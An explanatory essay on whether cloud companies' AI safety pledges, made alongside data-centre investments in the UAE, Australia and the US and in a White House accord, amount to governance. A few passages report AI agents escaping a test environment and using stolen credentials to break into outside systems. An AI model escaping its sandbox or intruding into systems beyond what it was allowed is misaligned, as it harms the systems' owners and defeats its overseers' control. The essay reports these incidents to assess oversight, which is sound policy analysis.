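# Do Cloud Companies' AI Safety Pledges, Made Alongside Infrastructure Investment, Amount to Governance?

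## Cloud companies, their investments and what counts as governance

Cloud computing is the business of renting out computers over the internet. Customers pay for the processing power, storage or ready-made software they use, and the provider owns and runs the machines in buildings called data centres. Many firms do this, four of them on a very large scale: Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

These large cloud providers matter to AI because they rent out compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. Training a frontier model (one at or near the most capable of its time) can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Few developers own that many, so most rent at least some. The providers also make public promises about the safety and security of AI, often on the same day as they announce a new data centre, and sometimes in an agreement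 with the government of the country where they will build it. People disagree about whether such promises govern anything, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they use the words "commitment" and "governance" for very different things.

### Four roles in one company

A large cloud provider can be a developer, a host, a seller of other companies' models and an investor at once. A promise it makes in one role does not automatically apply to the others.

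Google is a developer because it trains the Gemini models. Its parent company, Alphabet, described Gemini 3 in its annual report for 2025 as its most intelligent model so far, though Google has since replaced it. A developer decides what goes into a model, which tests it has to pass and when the public gets it, so its safety pledge concerns its own conduct.

Microsoft hosts OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's spending on Microsoft's servers is more than $23 billion, according to internal documents cited in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla*, a post on the reliability of AI services. Microsoft supplies the machines, and OpenAI decides what to train on them. How much of that work a host can see or stop is separate from how careful it is with its own models. Hosting and in-house research can also share equipment. Alphabet, for example, uses its custom AI chips for its own research and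 rents the same chips to customers.

Amazon sells other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. A business that wants to use Claude, Anthropic's model, can open an Amazon account, send its requests to Amazon and pay Amazon. Amazon did not train Claude, but it can turn a customer away or close an account.

The investor's role is the least visible and may involve the most money. By the end of 2024, Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic. Alphabet (2026) valued one group of its holdings in private companies at $124.3 billion in its report for the quarter ending in June, and most of that was a stake in a single company. Unrealised gains on the group were $77.4 billion that quarter, while Alphabet's revenue was $119.8 billion. Alphabet had also agreed to invest up to $20 billion more in a private company if it meets certain operational and financial milestones by 2030.

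Cloud companies both host and invest in some AI developers, which bears on how they supervise them. According to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, OpenAI and Anthropic account for over $1 trillion of the estimated $2 trillion in cloud orders on the books of Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, describes a smaller case from Alphabet's next quarterly report, a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority share. A host that cut off such a customer for unsafe conduct would lose revenue it had already told shareholders to expect, and would probably damage its own investment. However, a developer with a contract that large cannot easily move elsewhere, which could give the host more leverage. Determining which effect is stronger would require evidence beyond the sums involved.

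### What the investment figures count

On 30 October 2026, Bloomberg put the future spending commitments of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle at more than $3 trillion. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) divides this into $1.3 trillion in payments on leases that have yet to start and $1.9 trillion in other orders, such as equipment, buildings and energy. Meta builds data centres chiefly for its own products and is not one of the large cloud providers. Without its share of more than $800 billion, the other four companies' commitments come to very roughly $2.4 trillion. Alphabet has the largest share, at more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier.

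These are promises to pay, most of which do not yet appear among a company's debts. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) compares them to a family's signed lease on a holiday house for the next five summers. The family must pay, but the lease does not appear beside the mortgage on its balance sheet. Bloomberg's sum excludes existing leases and debt, as the Chinese outlet IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) notes, so it understates what the companies owe in total.

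The same figure is too high, though, as a measure of AI investment. It includes consumer hardware at Meta and content licensing at Alphabet and Amazon. The companies also define the categories differently, and Microsoft's figures for purchases and construction date from the end of June. The payments are spread over many years, with some due within months and some of Meta's leases running for 30 years. Capital expenditure is the better guide to annual spending. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) puts it at an expected $745 billion for four companies in 2026. Amazon alone has budgeted $220 billion for the year, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*.

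That last title refers to Bloomberg's previous count, in July, which left out Oracle. Part of the jump from $2.4 trillion to over $3 trillion within three months therefore comes from adding a fifth company. Alphabet's filings allow a cleaner comparison. At the end of June, Alphabet reported $707.0 billion in purchase commitments and $85.2 billion in leases that had not begun. By the end of September, in Rijo's reading of the next filing, the purchase commitments had risen by almost a third to $924.4 billion, and the leases had risen to $130.5 billion.

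Alphabet also provides backstops and guarantees, totalling $98.5 billion in the autumn filing, for data centres and power equipment that belong to other companies. If the tenant of such a data centre defaults, Alphabet owes the payments and may take over the lease or sublet it. Alphabet is therefore financially tied to buildings whose operations it does not direct, which will matter in determining how far a promise about "our" data centres extends.

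None of Bloomberg's categories measures safety spending. The totals are still useful for judging safety pledges because they show what these companies' commitments look like when a supplier or landlord insists on being able to rely on them. Alphabet's leases that have not yet started have non-cancelable terms of one to 26 years. Its energy contracts, some of which run to 2054, generally include substantial early termination fees and "take-or-pay" clauses, which require the buyer to pay for a minimum quantity of power even if it doesn't use it.

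### From press statement to statute

A pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a public promise that no law requires. Binding oversight combines duties set by a law, a licence or a regulator with a public body that can check whether a company meets them and penalise it if it does not. Several steps lie between the two, and an announcement about a new data centre may contain more than one of them.

The press statement is the weakest kind of pledge. A company writes it alone and can usually stop honouring it without telling anyone. It still has some legal weight. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, can act against a company that deceives its customers, and shareholders can sue over statements that misled them. But these cases depend on the statement being misleading, not on the pledge being broken. If a company says it "aims" to test its models and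 then tests few of them, a court has little basis for ruling against it.

A memorandum of understanding adds a second signature, often a government minister's. It sets out what both sides intend, may provide for regular meetings, and usually includes a statement that it creates no legal obligations. The government mostly gains standing to complain. It can ask what happened to the plan, and the company will find the question harder to ignore than if it came from a journalist.

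Courts can enforce contracts. A ministry that buys cloud services can write security requirements into the purchase and claim damages or leave if the provider falls short. A host can do the same to a developer through its terms of use. The weakness of contracts as governance is that the parties generally control them. Outsiders often cannot read them and usually cannot enforce them, and the two sides can agree to relax a clause at any time.

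Under a licence condition, a public authority allows an activity only on stated terms and can withdraw its permission. Data centres are already subject to this kind of control. A planning authority may approve a site on condition that the operator limits noise or water use, and may order work to stop if it does not. These conditions usually concern the building, and a planning officer has no say in what kind of model anyone trains inside. When one announcement covers electricity, jobs and AI safety, readers can easily miss that the parts about electricity may be enforceable while the parts about AI are not.

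Statute, at the top, applies to companies that never agreed to it. Alphabet's dispute with the European Union over Android, its operating system for phones, shows that binding law is powerful but slow. The European Commission fined the company €4.3 billion in July 2018 for breaking competition rules. A court reduced the fine to €4.1 billion in 2022, and Alphabet lost its final appeal in July 2026. It then paid $5.2 billion, including interest. Companies don't pay such sums over press statements, but this payment came eight years after the Commission's decision, and a frontier model is out of date much sooner.

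A vague statute with no regulator behind it can constrain a company less than a contract with a large termination fee, so the steps are not neatly ordered by strength. To judge whether a document governs anything, it therefore makes more sense to look at what it does than at its label.

### Five questions for any arrangement

Political scientists have faced a similar problem with treaties, which vary widely in how tightly they bind states. In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues proposed treating legal force as a matter of degree along three dimensions: how strong the obligation is, how precise the rule is, and how far the parties have delegated interpretation and enforcement to third parties. Research on industry self-regulation adds evidence about what happens when one of these is missing. This framework and the research suggest five questions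 that apply equally to press statements and statutes.

*Is the duty precise enough to be broken?* Almost any conduct is compatible with a promise to "develop AI responsibly", but outsiders can tell whether a company has kept a promise to publish the results of a named safety test within 30 days of releasing a model. AI changes so fast that the named test may be useless a year later, so companies reasonably ask for room to update their commitments. A duty can allow for updates and still specify what the company must do in the meantime.

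Even an exact promise means little if the only people checking it are those who made it or someone they hired. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested the effect of independent checking in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit when the true ones were higher. The researchers had some auditors assigned to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat a sample of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they visited cut their pollution. The equivalent questions for an AI pledge are who picks the outside tester, who pays the tester and who decides what the tester may publish.

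*Does a breach have a consequence?* The best-known evidence comes from the chemical industry. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, American chemical manufacturers set up a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared members with other chemical firms and found that the members were improving their environmental performance more slowly. It concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. This is one programme in one industry, and it does not show that every pledge is empty. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, studied American industrial sites under the Clean Air Act and found that companies were more likely to keep promises to police themselves where regulators inspected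 heavily. This suggests that pledges may change what companies do, but mostly where a regulator is already active. A breach can also have consequences other than a fine, such as a cloud host losing a government contract after breaking a security promise.

*Does the duty reach the developers and activities that carry the risk?* The four roles matter here because a promise about one may not cover another. A cloud provider may promise to test its own models for dangerous abilities, but even if that promise is precise, checked and has serious consequences if broken, it doesn't apply to a more capable model that a customer trains in the same building. A promise about the physical security of data centres would help protect that customer's model from theft, but it wouldn't cover what the customer does with the model.

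A company can replace a safety policy on its website in an afternoon without anyone else's consent, whereas Alphabet needs its landlord's consent to leave a 26-year data centre lease. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep the option to withdraw, including that a first attempt at a safety rule may turn out to be a bad one. But a company most wants to withdraw at times such as a rival's release or a shortage of money, when the pledge was supposed to restrain it.

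## What cloud companies promised when they announced investments

How easily a company can back out of a safety promise depends on what it signed, and the documents that accompany large AI investments vary widely. Microsoft describes its agreement in the United Arab Emirates as binding, while its memorandum in Australia has no legal effect. When Amazon announced an investment in computing for the US government, larger than Microsoft's in either country, it promised nothing about the safety of AI models.

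### A contract and a licence in the United Arab Emirates

In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft received a minority stake and a board seat for its president, Brad Smith, and G42 agreed to move its data platform to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which Microsoft described as a binding agreement to apply "world-class best practices" to developing AI securely and responsibly.

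Despite its name, the agreement is between two companies, Microsoft and G42. They drafted it in consultation with the American and Emirati governments and, according to a late 2025 Microsoft post on its Emirati investments, with members of both parties in Congress. Unless the agreement gives the two governments rights of their own, only Microsoft and G42 can sue to enforce it. Outsiders cannot check whether it does, because Microsoft's public descriptions summarise the duties without reproducing the clauses.

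According to the same post, both companies must at least match American standards for the security of their buildings and networks, technology exports and transfers, data handling, responsible AI, and "know your customer" practices, which are checks on who is renting the computers. Microsoft has to obey American export law anyway, so the agreement probably changes more for G42, which takes on American standards by contract. The customer checks are unusual for a safety pledge because they concern the companies' role as hosts of other people's computing.

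The agreement also addresses the models themselves. Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024) reported that G42 was adopting Microsoft's responsible AI policies. These require digital safety and cybersecurity plans for training and deploying models, and "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. An inspector could check whether a red-teaming process exists, but would find it much harder to tell what counts as a breach, because Microsoft did not specify which tests a G42 model has to pass or what happens if it fails.

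The checking is mostly internal. A joint compliance committee meets every quarter, and the two companies' teams review progress every week. Microsoft also mentions "support and oversight" by both governments, but it does not describe what that involves, such as whether they can inspect the data centres or read the committee's papers. The Emirati government is an awkward overseer for a company that Microsoft calls the UAE's "sovereign AI company". Microsoft also has a conflict of interest, because it would be enforcing the agreement against a business that it partly owns and helps direct. It does have strong leverage, because G42's platform runs on Azure and Microsoft could restrict the service without going to court, if it were willing to lose the revenue.

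The stake in G42 is a small part of the programme. Microsoft expects to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and the end of 2029. About $10.1 billion is capital spending on data centres, and roughly $3.6 billion is local operating expenses and the cost of goods sold, which many people would not call investment. The data centres need advanced American chips, and Microsoft had to obtain licences from the US Commerce Department to export them.

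Microsoft has received two rounds of these licences. The first, from the Biden administration, allowed it to build up computing power equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, in the form of a far smaller number of much newer GB300 chips. Microsoft credits the first round largely to its work on meeting "strong cybersecurity, national security, and other technology conditions", and writes that the second involved "updated and stringent technology safeguards".

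Those conditions are no more public than the G42 agreement, as the Commerce Department does not usually publish individual licences. But the department sets them, so Microsoft and G42 cannot agree between themselves to relax them, as they could with a clause in their contract. The department can also refuse the next shipment, revoke a licence or seek penalties from an exporter that breaks the terms.

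If a company on an American trade blacklist rented the chips in Abu Dhabi under a false name and Microsoft failed to check, this would probably breach both the customer checks in the contract and the security conditions in the licence. The Commerce Department could then act even if Microsoft and G42 did not want it to. If G42 instead released a powerful model without any red teaming, that would seem to violate the policies it adopted, and Microsoft could object. But the department might have no grounds to intervene, because the licence conditions, as Microsoft describes them, concern the security of the technology. The safety of G42's models therefore rests on the contract. The licences could conceivably incorporate the contract, which would let the US government enforce all of it, but Microsoft does not say that they do when it describes either document.

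### The Australian memorandum

Microsoft announced its Australian investment on 23 April 2026, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, appeared with Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. The company promised A$25 billion (US$18 billion) in capital and operating spending by the end of 2029. It planned to expand its data centre footprint by more than 140 per cent, train three million Australians in AI skills by 2028 and extend a cyber defence programme to more government agencies. It also promised to work with the new Australian AI Safety Institute so that the growth of AI infrastructure would be "safe as well as sovereign".

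On the same day, the Industry Minister, Tim Ayres, signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft. The Australian Government (2026) published the whole text, which makes it much easier to assess than the G42 agreement. The memorandum is "a statement of intent and is not intended to have legal effect". The A$25 billion does not appear in it. Microsoft only "intends to continue investing" in Australian computing capacity, on top of A$5 billion it announced in 2023.

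The verbs in the memorandum show fairly precisely how far Microsoft was willing to go on each subject. Microsoft "commits to meeting" the government's expectations of data centre developers, which is the firmest wording. It "will engage in technical exchanges and collaborative research" on frontier AI safety with safety institutes, including Australia's. It "intends to collaborate" with the Australian institute on emotional dependency and overreliance among chatbot users. On wider trust and safety problems, the two sides "will also explore" opportunities.

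Microsoft could probably satisfy the memorandum's safety paragraphs with a few meetings a year. It does not have to give the institute a model to test, share results before a release or delay a release because of the institute's findings. The closest the memorandum comes to testing is an exchange about "methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities", a discussion of how to test a model. The press release leaves a stronger impression because in it Microsoft promises to support the institute's mandate to "monitor, test and evaluate advanced AI systems", and readers could easily assume that these systems include Microsoft's own.

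Microsoft has accepted more in the United States and Britain. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes agreements with the American centre and Britain's AI Security Institute that include joint work to test its frontier models and assess their safeguards. The Australian wording may be weaker mainly because Australia's institute is new and may not have the staff to test a frontier model, rather than because Microsoft was reluctant. The Australian terms could also change. In briefing papers that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom of information law, officials wrote that the memorandum would work like a "head agreement", with departments negotiating more detailed arrangements later.

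One such arrangement, on cyber security and the resilience of critical infrastructure, followed within seven weeks. IDM's *Canberra And Microsoft Align on Digital Resilience* notes that it is also a non-binding memorandum. The announcement of the memorandum did not name the agencies that would join the expanded cyber defence programme or give a schedule.

Jane Livesey, who runs Microsoft's business in Australia and New Zealand, signed the memorandum for Microsoft. The briefing papers identify the party as Microsoft Pty Limited, the local subsidiary, but its American parent makes the decisions about Microsoft's frontier models. The memorandum's only provision for this is that the subsidiary "may work with" the parent where appropriate.

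The briefing papers also cast some doubt on the idea that Australia obtained safety promises in return for hosting the investment. Microsoft's press release describes the A$25 billion as "underpinned by" the memorandum, and Ayres and Charlton's *New agreement on AI collaboration with Microsoft* presents the two together, as investment "on terms that work for Australians". But officials planned for Ayres to sign the memorandum before an 8.30 am meeting with Nadella, where Nadella would reveal the size of the investment. Officials were guessing at A$10–20 billion, and a government that doesn't yet know the sum can hardly have traded particular safety terms for it. Nadella's visit seems to have set the timetable, as the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet also planned for Ayres to sign while Nadella was there.

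Australia also conceded little, since the memorandum gives Microsoft no advantage in government purchasing, grants or regulatory decisions. This protected the government from accusations of favouritism, but it left ministers with no benefit to withdraw if Microsoft's cooperation with the institute produced no results.

Microsoft committed to meeting the Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026). The expectations create no new legal duties, but federal regulators will not prioritise energy-intensive proposals that are not closely aligned with them. This gives the government real leverage, because losing priority would be a serious setback for a company that wants to more than double its capacity by 2029. Competition for priority may be strong. Out-Law's *Australian government unveils prioritised support for ‘national interest’ data centres*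 cites a forecast of A$85–135 billion in data centre investment within a decade.

The expectations cover the national interest, energy, water, jobs and research, but not model safety. Developers should pay their share of the cost of power lines, use non-drinking water where they can, train apprentices and offer start-ups computing time on favourable terms. Operators should also protect sensitive data and limit physical and digital access to their buildings, which is the only expectation relevant to dangerous AI. This may deter thieves, but it sets no conditions on what Microsoft or its customers train there. Australia therefore has some power to hold Microsoft to its promise on water but almost none to hold it to its promise on AI safety, even though both appear in the same memorandum.

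### Amazon's computing for the US government

In late 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for American government agencies, with construction starting in 2026. The project would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, comparable to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Agencies would use it to run Amazon's Nova models, Anthropic's Claude and several open-weight models, and to train their own.

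In the announcement, Amazon often mentions security, by which it means protecting government data. It will add the new capacity to its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, which it keeps separate from its ordinary commercial service. Its first Top Secret region, which opened in 2014, is "air-gapped", meaning it has no connection to the public internet. Amazon also promises agencies tools for security, compliance and governance, all for handling classified and other controlled information.

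Amazon's promise to protect classified data has substance because the government must accredit a data centre before it can hold secret material. The government also sets the standard, checks the work, and can take its business elsewhere if Amazon falls short. Nearly every promise that cloud companies have made about AI models has weaker checks and weaker consequences for failure.

However, Amazon made no promise about the models. It did not commit to testing them for dangerous abilities before agencies use them, or to limiting what agencies may train. An air gap keeps foreign spies away from a model and may stop a misbehaving model from reaching the internet, which is a safety benefit. But a model that gives an analyst confident, false advice is just as likely to do so in a Top Secret region. Agencies may have their own testing rules, and contracts may add others, but neither would make Amazon's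 $50 billion announcement a pledge on AI safety.

The words "up to" also set a maximum on spending but no minimum, so Amazon could build half as much and its statement would still be true.

### The White House accord

The most direct promise about frontier models is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed at a lunch in Washington on 29 September 2026. Trump has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. He made the accord's text public by posting it on his social network, Truth Social. It has fewer than 400 words and only four substantive points, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

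Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from breaking into other systems "in unintended ways";
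- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company acts on them.

Banks use a similar arrangement, which is sensible because the people who run a control are poorly placed to notice that it has failed. Others check their work, and the board hears from both groups. The reference to hacking was topical because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had got into outside systems during tests.

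The accord is much less specific about what the controls must achieve, and it sets no threshold at which a company must stop training or withhold a model. A company could have all four layers, find that its newest model is very good at designing pathogens, and release it with its board's full knowledge. The company also chooses its own auditor, the arrangement that produced flattering readings in the Gujarat pollution study. The auditors report to the board committee, and their findings don't go to a government or the public under any of the four layers.

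Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no regulatory requirements and carries no penalties. The companies agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, and committed to follow them in the meantime. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads the accord as Washington's formal adoption of industry self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

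The September text had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them in full. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. These dates make the accord more useful because they make missed commitments easier to identify. On New Year's Day, for example, anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor. But the commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

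Companies the accord would cover had a large part in writing it. In *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Stan (2026) cites reports by Semafor and Politico that the idea came from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, after a conversation with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner. Zuckerberg discussed it with Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and circulated a draft before the lunch. Huang gathered support among the guests, and he and administration officials helped shape the text. The companies' involvement helps explain why the text is so short and has no penalties. It doesn't make the accord worthless, because companies know which controls they can run and are perhaps more likely to follow rules they helped write.

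The six signatories are Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the December statement lists under SpaceX. Google is the only large cloud provider among them. Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed. Oracle didn't sign either.

It is not clear why Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the accord, which was for companies training frontier models. Microsoft uses the term "frontier models" for its own systems in its agreements with the American and British testing bodies, and Amazon trains the Nova family. Nvidia signed even though its main business is chips, so the two companies' business of renting out computers probably does not explain their absence. They may have had legal objections, disliked a text that a competitor had drafted, or seen no benefit in joining. Their absence is weak evidence about how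 seriously either company takes safety, particularly since Microsoft had already agreed to outside testing elsewhere.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, so it does not cover the models they train themselves. It does cover some of the most capable models that run on their machines, because OpenAI and Anthropic signed. The accord does not oblige any cloud company, including Google, to supervise the developers that rent its machines. Google's signature commits it to audits of the controls on Gemini. A developer that rents Google's chips and has not signed has no obligations under the accord, and Google has not promised to impose any.

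Google is also the clearest case of a cloud company making a safety pledge at an event that also served to support its building plans. After the lunch, Trump took questions outside the White House with the executives behind him and repeated his support for rapidly expanding data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes him predicting that the companies would make "massive contributions to communities". The accord contains no such promise. It also does not make permission to build depend on safety, so a company that ignored all four layers would not lose any of the president's support for its data centres under the accord's terms.

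### Promises to neighbours and electricity customers

The companies have since put some of those contributions in writing. Opposition to data centres was a prominent issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, and in the weeks before the vote the companies made new promises to the places where they want to build. Huamani (2026), in *Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft promise less secrets, more money*, describes the "Amazon Data Center Commitment", under which Amazon will use backup diesel generators with a better environmental rating and disclose more about its energy and water use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have also stopped requiring local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, which had often kept residents from learning about a project until it appeared on a municipal board's agenda. Meta is reviewing its use of such agreements, and Google emphasises early public consultation.

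None of this concerns AI safety, although a title such as "Data Center Commitment" could easily suggest that it does.

The community pledges are still a useful comparison because some are much more precise than the safety pledges. A town official knows whether Amazon has asked for a signature on a non-disclosure agreement, and an engineer can look up a generator's rating. Companies are probably more precise here because local boards can refuse permits. Such refusals have become a bottleneck for the industry, so a company that gives a vague assurance may lose a site. No one who received a safety promise in Canberra or at the White House had an equivalent power to block a training run.

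A permit gives officials leverage mainly before construction, and the critics do not think this leverage has produced enough. Several Senate Democrats argued in an October report that the companies aggressively seek tax breaks and do not pay the full cost of expanding the electricity grid for their data centres. Sam Burleigh, who helped found a residents' group in rural Pennsylvania, called the companies' commitments "propaganda". Evidence can settle the dispute over electricity, because investigators can compare what a data centre pays with the cost of supplying it from the grid. A state regulator can then adjust the rates to cover the difference. But there is not yet an agreed way to calculate whether a developer has covered its share of the risk from a frontier model.

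### The cases under the five questions

The table applies the five questions to each arrangement. It lists the G42 contract separately from the export licences, and the Australian memorandum's safety paragraphs separately from the expectations of data centre developers, because different people can enforce each one. Where a text is not public, the entries are based on Microsoft's descriptions of it.

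| Arrangement | Precise enough to break? | Independent check? | Consequence of a breach? | Reaches the developers and activities that carry the risk? | Can the company withdraw alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement | Unclear without the clauses | Joint company committee; some government oversight, of unknown depth | Contract claims or loss of service, if the other company acts | Yes for G42's models; other customers face identity checks | Unknown |
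| US export licences for the UAE | Probably | US Commerce Department | Loss of licences, penalties | Covers use of the chips; no known condition on model safety | No, while it relies on the licensed chips |
| Australian memorandum, safety paragraphs | Barely | None | None beyond embarrassment | Microsoft only, with no promise to submit models for testing | Yes |
| Australian expectations of data centres | In part | Federal regulators, when they assess proposals | Lower priority for approval | No; energy, water, jobs, research and site security | Yes, at the cost of priority |
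| Amazon's US government computing | Yes for data protection; no for the sum | Government accreditation | Loss of classified work | No promise about models | Spending yes; security rules no |
| White House accord | In part, since December | Auditors that the companies choose | None in the text | Six signatories' own models; no duty on hosts to supervise tenants | Yes |
| Community and electricity pledges | Some of them | Local officials for some; company disclosures for others | Possible refusal of future permits | No; a different subject | Mostly yes |

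## The case for and against counting pledges as governance

President Trump conceded that no court could enforce the White House accord when he called it "morally binding", and the accord's critics agree. People disagree about whether a promise without legal force can still change what companies do, and whether it makes binding rules more or less likely.

Early reactions to the accord divided along these lines. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, which uses the accord's other name, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation. Londono, writing on the blog of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, added that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told NPR that "robust legal liability, regulation"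 and an end to the race between developers were the only way to reduce the harm. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the government was showing that it had heard people's concerns while still believing that regulation inhibits innovation.

Two of the most detailed demands for legislation came shortly before the accord, so they are objections to voluntary promises in general rather than to the accord itself. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, sent the first to the Senate's leaders on 16 September (ARI, 2026). On 24 September, the attorneys general (chief legal officers) of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa asked Congress to regulate the industry immediately.

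### Speed and inside knowledge

Defenders of pledges often argue first that the law is slow. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that AI changes faster than legislatures and regulators can respond. Soft law means norms without legal force, such as codes of conduct, technical standards and company pledges. Companies can adopt these quickly, revise them when they turn out to be wrong and apply them in every country where they operate. A statute usually applies only within one jurisdiction and may take years to amend.

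The accord is a reasonably good example of companies acting faster than legislators. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Six companies signed the accord less than eleven weeks later, while Congress was still at an impasse. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House task force report. But some legislatures move faster than Congress. California passed a law on audit standards in the same month as the accord, though its legislators had presumably been working on it for longer.

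Companies also know their own systems better than outsiders do. Trump told reporters after the signing that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". A developer can see a model misbehave during training, months before the public can use it, and its engineers are the ones who can add a control at that point. A control written into a statute would probably soon be out of date.

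However, this argument is hard to reconcile with the accord, which relies on an external auditor to assess the controls on these models. If a hired auditor can do that, a government inspector with similar skills and the same access should be able to as well.

The attorneys general argue that the companies already knew about the risks but failed to act. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) attributes the agents' behaviour to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving its goal and penalises failed attempts. This training can teach a model to take reckless measures, a problem the statement describes as "known to the industry for years". *Attorney General Rayfield Urges Congress to Set Safety Rules* (Nguyen, 2026), a statement from Oregon's justice department, adds that OpenAI knew what its programs could do but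 did not monitor or stop them.

These are accusations by law enforcement officials, not findings of a court. But on the day of the accord, The New York Times similarly reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI had the relevant expertise but lacked anyone with both the authority and the will to make the executives use it. A pledge could help if it gave an internal safety team the power to stop a release, but the accord doesn't include that provision.

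### Who can hold a company to its word

A public pledge gives people a specific commitment to hold the company to. Employees can quote it to their managers, customers can ask for evidence that the company has kept it, and a regulator may be able to treat it as a claim that has to be true.

American privacy law is probably the best precedent for counting pledges as governance. In the late 1990s, websites began publishing privacy policies, mostly without a law requiring them to. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then treated breaking a policy as a deceptive business practice, which made these voluntary documents a source of legal duties. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), argued that the agency's settlements had come to work much like case law, and that lawyers studied them when advising other companies.

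The precedent only partly supports the defenders. "We will not sell your email address" is much easier to test than "we will develop AI responsibly". The FTC also has to choose to bring the case. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, and Duball noted that he left out the FTC. The omission doesn't limit the agency's powers, but it gives no sign that the president expected the FTC to enforce the accord. Critics can also cite the same history as a warning, because although the FTC's work made privacy policies matter, Congress had still not passed a general privacy law by 2025.

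Employees are well placed to notice a broken promise, but they depend on their managers or the press to act. OpenAI's staff raised concerns about security, but the public learned of them only after the attacks. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Resignations like this attract attention, but a company can usually replace the employee. A specific pledge would at least let a whistleblower identify what the company had failed to do, a claim that is harder to dismiss than a general warning.

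Investors have more leverage. In a prospectus for its share sale, which leaked in September, Anthropic warned potential investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and, in Duball's account, of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". This was unusually frank, but it may be the result of binding law, because American securities law makes companies liable for misleading statements in a prospectus. Investors may also read such warnings and buy anyway. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Meanwhile, the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to press reports that Basu cites.

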